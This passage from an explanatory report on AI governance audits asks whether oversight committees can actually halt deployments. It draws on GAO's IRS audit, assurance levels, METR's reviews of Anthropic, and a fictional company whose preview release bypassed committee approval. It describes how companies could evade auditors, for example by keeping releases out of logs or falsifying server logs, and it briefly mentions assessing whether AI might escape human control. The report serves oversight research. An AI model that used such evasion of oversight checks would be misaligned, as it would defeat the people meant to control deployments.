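The policy gives the board the final decision on pilots that skip safeguards, but it also lists certifying those pilots among the duties of the chief data and analytics officer, who co-chairs the board. An auditor should check whose decision appears on the first few certificates and whether the board had already voted when they were issued.

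### What GAO found in the inventory

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the IRS's use of AI, the quality of its AI inventory and its management of AI investments. The auditors tested the inventory for gaps and inconsistent dates, compared some entries with technical documents and interviewed officials. They also looked for systems missing from the inventory.

The inventory grew from ten AI uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of all entries didn't state how the system was expected to benefit the agency, and nearly a tenth omitted the system's status or stage of development. Some entries were very late. For example, the IRS began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025.

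Several AI tools that help investigators build criminal cases were missing. Officials told GAO they knew about the governance process but not that it applied to tools they had bought. The procurement office had tried some keyword searches but had not reviewed all of its existing contracts for AI, and thousands of documents remained unexamined.

These gaps matter for the board's former veto because, under the 2024 policy, a project had to be entered in the inventory before it could reach the board. If the criminal investigation tools were already close to live use at that time, the board would probably never have heard of them and so could not have vetoed them.

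GAO was also concerned that responsibility was fragmented. Business units started and ran their own projects, a governance team kept the inventory, and the AI Assurance Team and the board reviewed individual projects until March 2025. No group managed AI investments across the whole agency. Under the 2024 policy, the board was supposed to oversee the full portfolio, but officials said it concentrated on deciding whether individual high-risk projects were ready. GAO was mainly worried about waste, and found at least six tools across five business units for extracting data from paper tax forms.

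#### A veto that nobody tested

GAO did not test the board's power to stop a system, though its audit ran from April 2024 to March 2026 and was under way the entire time the board had a veto. The report doesn't include the number of projects the board reviewed, its votes, or whether it ever refused a project. GAO was answering different questions, and finding out what AI an agency has is a reasonable place to start, but the evidence for a test should have been easy to get.

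The auditors would have needed a list of high-risk systems that went live between May 2024 and March 2025, built partly from contracts and system logs because the inventory was incomplete. They could then have searched the archive that the policy required for a majority vote dated before each launch. A recorded refusal would have been especially valuable, provided they also confirmed that the system stayed out of use. They could also have counted the high-risk systems that business units approved for themselves in the 11 months after the suspension. Under the 2025 policy, those systems might face a later review, so an auditor could now check whether that review took place.

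In 2025, the IRS chief technology officer's team paused or suspended support for ten of its 11 AI projects because it had lost about half its staff. The agency also cancelled a contract for a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it. These cases are good evidence that the IRS can stop its AI projects, but the board had nothing to do with them.

### Follow-up on the recommendations

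Agencies nearly always accept audit recommendations, so acceptance is weak evidence that they will follow through. The IRS agreed in November 2024 to speed up work on its governance structure, then suspended the main parts of it four months later. The February 2026 policy restored some of that structure, but the governance team told GAO that it had lost more than three-quarters of its staff. The team had also stopped its quality reviews of the inventory in early 2025.

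GAO's own eight recommendations ask the IRS to:

- identify the AI skills it lacks and plan how to fill the gaps;
- check the quality of inventory entries;
- improve its guidance on how to complete them;
- make clear to staff that the inventory covers contracted and law enforcement AI;
- find existing contracts that involve AI;
- coordinate between business units to avoid duplicate projects;
- report how each project serves the agency's goals;
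- measure the results.

The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations. Its 2026 policy addressed part of the fourth before GAO published, so GAO narrowed that recommendation. None of the eight would give a board the power to refuse a system. By December 2025, the IRS had carried out only two of 16 recommendations from three previous GAO reports that touched on its use of AI.

The ATO made some corrections during the ANAO's audit. In December 2024 it completed an ethics assessment for the work-related expenses models, more than three years after it deployed the first of the main risk models. That was too late to influence the decision to deploy, though the assessment could still lead to changes. The ATO expected to finish a register of its models by March 2025, an AI policy by December 2025 and a model monitoring system by December 2026. The first two dates have passed, so a follow-up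 audit could request the finished register and policy. The new committee's minutes would be more revealing, particularly if they show that it sent a model back.

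## How strong a conclusion the auditor can give

The three tax agency audits reached no conclusion on whether a committee could stop a system. An auditor who does test this still has to decide how firmly to state the result. That depends on the assurance level, which is how confident the auditor is in a conclusion given the access and testing behind it. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high assurance level doesn't mean the company did well.

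### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors in established fields usually give either limited or reasonable assurance. Under the ISAE 3000 standard, a limited conclusion takes a negative form and a reasonable one a positive form. For the company that built Heron, they might read:

- Limited: "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that any Tier 3 system reached users without the committee's approval."
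- Reasonable: "In our opinion, every Tier 3 system had the committee's approval before it reached users."

A limited-assurance conclusion may be true only because the auditor didn't look very hard, which a hurried reader could miss. For instance, if the auditor checked a random sample of 25 of the 60 high-risk releases and found no problems, that would support a limited-assurance conclusion but not a reasonable-assurance one.

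Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. A careful auditor can give it and still miss a well-made forgery.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for AI developers. The table lists what each level offers an auditor of a committee. The costs are estimates from January 2026, which the paper gives "with very high uncertainty".

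| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor sees of decisions | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Organisation chart, written statements from the company, interviews about reporting lines, some information on decisions about one system | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
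| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Release checklists, escalation logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across the company | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any process or decision, internal messages about safety, major decisions as they happen | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties |
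| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with several separate audit teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The records that matter most for judging a committee's power (release checklists, escalation logs and decision records) become part of the audit at AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so the report would repeat management's claim that "the committee approves every high-risk release" in much the same words.

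Whether an auditor would find Heron's forty preview customers depends on the level of the audit. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the charter and perhaps the refusal of 12 March, and would report that the committee was diligent. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare the refusal with release records and would probably find the customers, provided Heron was in the sample. But if the release team had known that the preview broke the rules and had kept it out of the release log, an AAL-2 auditor could easily miss it, because an audit at that level assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 auditor would have a good chance of catching it, with the right to examine any system and read safety messages as people send them. AAL-4 is for a company that would falsify the server logs too.

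The last two columns show the paper's expectations. Nobody has measured how often auditors at each level catch a bypass. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote, and that AAL-2 would be by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, also with heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

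The scale was built for auditing a whole company, so each level combines access to governance records with access to models. An auditor of a committee needs far less access to models, except when checking whether systems labelled low-risk really are low-risk. A review of one committee could therefore probably reach AAL-2 depth on governance for well under $1 million, but the auditor shouldn't then describe the company as having passed an AAL-2 audit.

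A company may also refuse access to some records. If it has no adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, if the company won't show the approval for one launch, the auditor shouldn't assume that the approval exists.

### Why board minutes rank lowest

Homewood and colleagues put board minutes in the structural tier, the lowest of their four evidence tiers, because they regard minutes as a high-level account of how a company means to govern itself. Without logs or messages to check the minutes against, a reviewer can't tell whether practice has drifted from the policy.

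That slightly undervalues good minutes, because a minute that identifies the build, the vote and the conditions describes an event rather than an intention. But it is still the committee's own account, so the auditor needs a source from a higher tier to confirm it.

| Tier | Evidence about a committee | What it can support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Charter, board minutes, interviews with executives | The committee has the power on paper |
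| Procedural | Approval emails, request tickets, standard escalation threads | Staff asked for approval and got an answer |
| Operational | Staff interviews, attendance at meetings, urgent messages | How people behave when a launch is in dispute |
| Technical | System logs, tests of the live release gate | When a system went live, and whether a halt stops it |

No single tier is enough. The auditor can use a log to prove that a model stopped answering at 11:05, but needs the decision record to find out who wanted it stopped.

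### Grading and disclosing the result

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to grade compliance. The reviewer can grade each promise as the company wrote it, for instance as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. This is cheap and easy to follow, but two reviewers may disagree about what a vague promise requires. The reviewer can instead test the specific controls behind each promise. Finally, the reviewer can rate how mature a process is on a five-step scale from "reactive" to "optimized", usually with the middle step as the target.

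Testing controls is the best way to assess a committee. A maturity rating measures how orderly a process is, so a committee could rate well for good agendas and timely papers even if management ignores its refusals. Control results can also mislead if the auditor averages them. A company that passes 19 of 20 controls scores 95% even if the failed control is the one that stops unapproved launches. The auditor should report that failure separately.

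The company can then disclose nothing, the fact that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with planned fixes. It can also give different readers different versions. Technology companies often advertise a security certificate but show the report behind it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

The paper's least demanding package, labelled "minimalist", combines a large accounting firm, structural sources and a public acknowledgement that the review happened. That may be a reasonable start for a first review of a whole safety framework. For an audit of whether a committee can halt a deployment, it is nearly worthless to outsiders, because the firm could read the charter and minutes and find no power to stop anything, and the company could still announce that it had undergone an independent review. Brundage and colleagues would require more, including a public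 summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the company writes the summary, the auditor must attest that it is fair. The board and relevant executives would get the full report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Two assessments published in November 2026 by METR, an evaluation organisation, show what an outside reviewer can learn with inside access and how much of it a company can keep from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. The reviewers held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that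 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

#### What METR disputed

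In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic called it "plausible" that it had exceeded that factor. Brinsa writes that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

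An outsider with only the public report couldn't have found that gap. The same method would work on a committee by comparing what a company publishes about a release decision with what its members wrote down.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

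Auditors of committees should copy that table. They should also expect fewer redactions, because knowing how and when a committee voted doesn't help a competitor train a better model. The people whose release decisions are under audit shouldn't choose what to redact. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer was one of the two people who made release decisions.

#### Whether METR examined the decision-makers

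METR asked about the speed of research, and the accounts by Bot Mutiny and Brinsa mention no charter, minutes or votes among METR's evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has passages on governance and the review before internal deployment, but METR's November review covered only the section on automated research.

An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came closer to the subject by assessing the section that describes the internal deployment review. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A review on those terms can judge whether a described process sounds adequate, but not whether anyone followed it.

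METR's reviews are therefore no evidence for or against a power to halt deployments at Anthropic. They do show that an outsider can get the evidence for a test. Brinsa notes that one of METR's most useful facts was the date each model became available to most employees. An auditor who compared those dates with the dates of internal approvals would have half of a completeness test for internal use.

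Outside evaluators may become able to check whether a release got the approval that the developer's rules require. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions. Dario Amodei had said in September that such embedded evaluators would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which should include release approvals.

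### Who pays, who sets the scope and who accredits

An auditor of a committee asks whether its members can afford to say no to management. Readers should ask the same about the auditor.

#### Payment

Brundage and colleagues do not want audit fees to depend on the result, or lead auditors to own shares in the company they audit. Even then, an auditor may soften a finding to win next year's contract. Other fields therefore limit how much of a firm's annual fees can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. A firm that charges $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need at least $10 million a year in fees to stay within the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be higher for small AI evaluation firms, which may struggle to earn that much. For AAL-3 audits, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

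METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. A reviewer can also depend on a company without being paid by it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and doubts that an accountant with such ties could legally do the audit.

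The objection about access is the strongest, because METR's work at Anthropic would end if it lost access. But METR has criticised Anthropic in public more than once. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. That is decent evidence that METR will report bad news. It doesn't show that Anthropic would tolerate worse news, such as a finding that executives had launched a model despite a committee's refusal.

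#### Scope

A company can also get a good result by narrowing the question it asks the auditor. A firm hired to check "whether the committee followed its procedures for the releases submitted to it" could do flawless work and never learn of a release that nobody submitted. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit, and to report what they left out and why. For an oversight committee, the exclusion to look for is any limit on which deployments the audit covered.

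#### Accreditation

Desai complains that the White House Accord doesn't define who may assess the companies. In her example, a firm helps an AI developer design its safety controls, then agrees to a narrow review of those controls and issues a favourable report. Nothing in the Accord rules this out. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent checks on the quality of assessments, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, an assurance firm that would probably gain business from such rules, but her example is still a good one.

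The problem Desai describes remains even when a company sets sensible terms for its evaluators. Anthropic says its evaluators need expertise in frontier models, shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. These are good terms, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

Cotra (2026) offers a better reply in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. On her view, accrediting assessors now would certify people in a science that barely exists, and companies would do better to publish their evidence so that others can debate it.

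Cotra's argument is persuasive for the risks of models but much weaker for committees, because auditors have long known how to check whether an approval came before a launch. Accreditation could start with that check. Brundage and colleagues propose an accrediting body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their credentials.

### Four findings about a committee

The strength of the auditor's conclusion depends mostly on whether the charter (or another governing document) obliges management to obey the committee, and whether the records show that the committee stopped a release management still wanted. The findings below are for versions of the fictional company.

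| Charter | Halt against management's wishes | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Shown | "The committee had the power to halt Tier 3 releases and stopped one that management wanted, but two other deployments reached users without its approval." |
| Strong | Not shown | "The committee has the power to halt Tier 3 releases on paper, and a rehearsed halt worked, but we found no dispute that tested whether management would obey." |
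| Weak | Shown | "Management held back one release because the committee objected, but no rule obliged it to do so." |
| Weak | Not shown | "The committee cannot halt a high-risk deployment, because the company's governing documents leave that decision to management." |

**Strong charter, halt shown.** This finding assumes that Heron's general release was still on the launch calendar when the committee refused it, and that the logs confirm it never went out. The auditor needs at least AAL-2 access to establish that. The company will be tempted to leave the second half of the sentence, which covers Heron's preview and Kestrel's web access, out of its press release. One halt doesn't prove that the committee could stop the company's best-selling product.

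If the committee has a strong charter but hasn't been shown to halt a deployment, the auditor can give reasonable assurance about its design, but not about what would happen in a dispute. The absence of a halt shouldn't count heavily against the committee, since a good one can easily go 20 reviews without refusing anything. On public evidence, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee fits this case. Its authority is set out in a signed memorandum, but there is no public account of it halting a deployment or rehearsing a halt.

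If a committee has a weak charter but the records show that it halted a deployment, the auditor can conclude that it had influence, but not that it has the power to halt. The nearest real case is Axon's ethics board, although it took nine resignations to get a pause and other pressures probably helped. The auditor should say what the influence depended on, because it may disappear when a respected chair retires or a chief executive stops listening.

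**Weak charter, no halt shown.** This is the least welcome finding and the easiest to support. The auditor has to read every document that could grant the power to halt a deployment, including board resolutions and agreements with regulators, but doesn't need server logs. Even an AAL-1 audit could support it, if the company hands over all the documents. The IRS board was in this position from March 2025, when a memo suspended its role in AI governance.

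Every finding also needs a date and a list of the changes that would invalidate it. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse when a key assumption stops being true, and suggest a deep review of governance once or twice a year. For a committee, those changes would include an amended charter, a new majority of members, or a new way to deploy systems. If an auditor had confirmed the IRS board's veto on 10 March 2025, the finding would have been correct for only one day.
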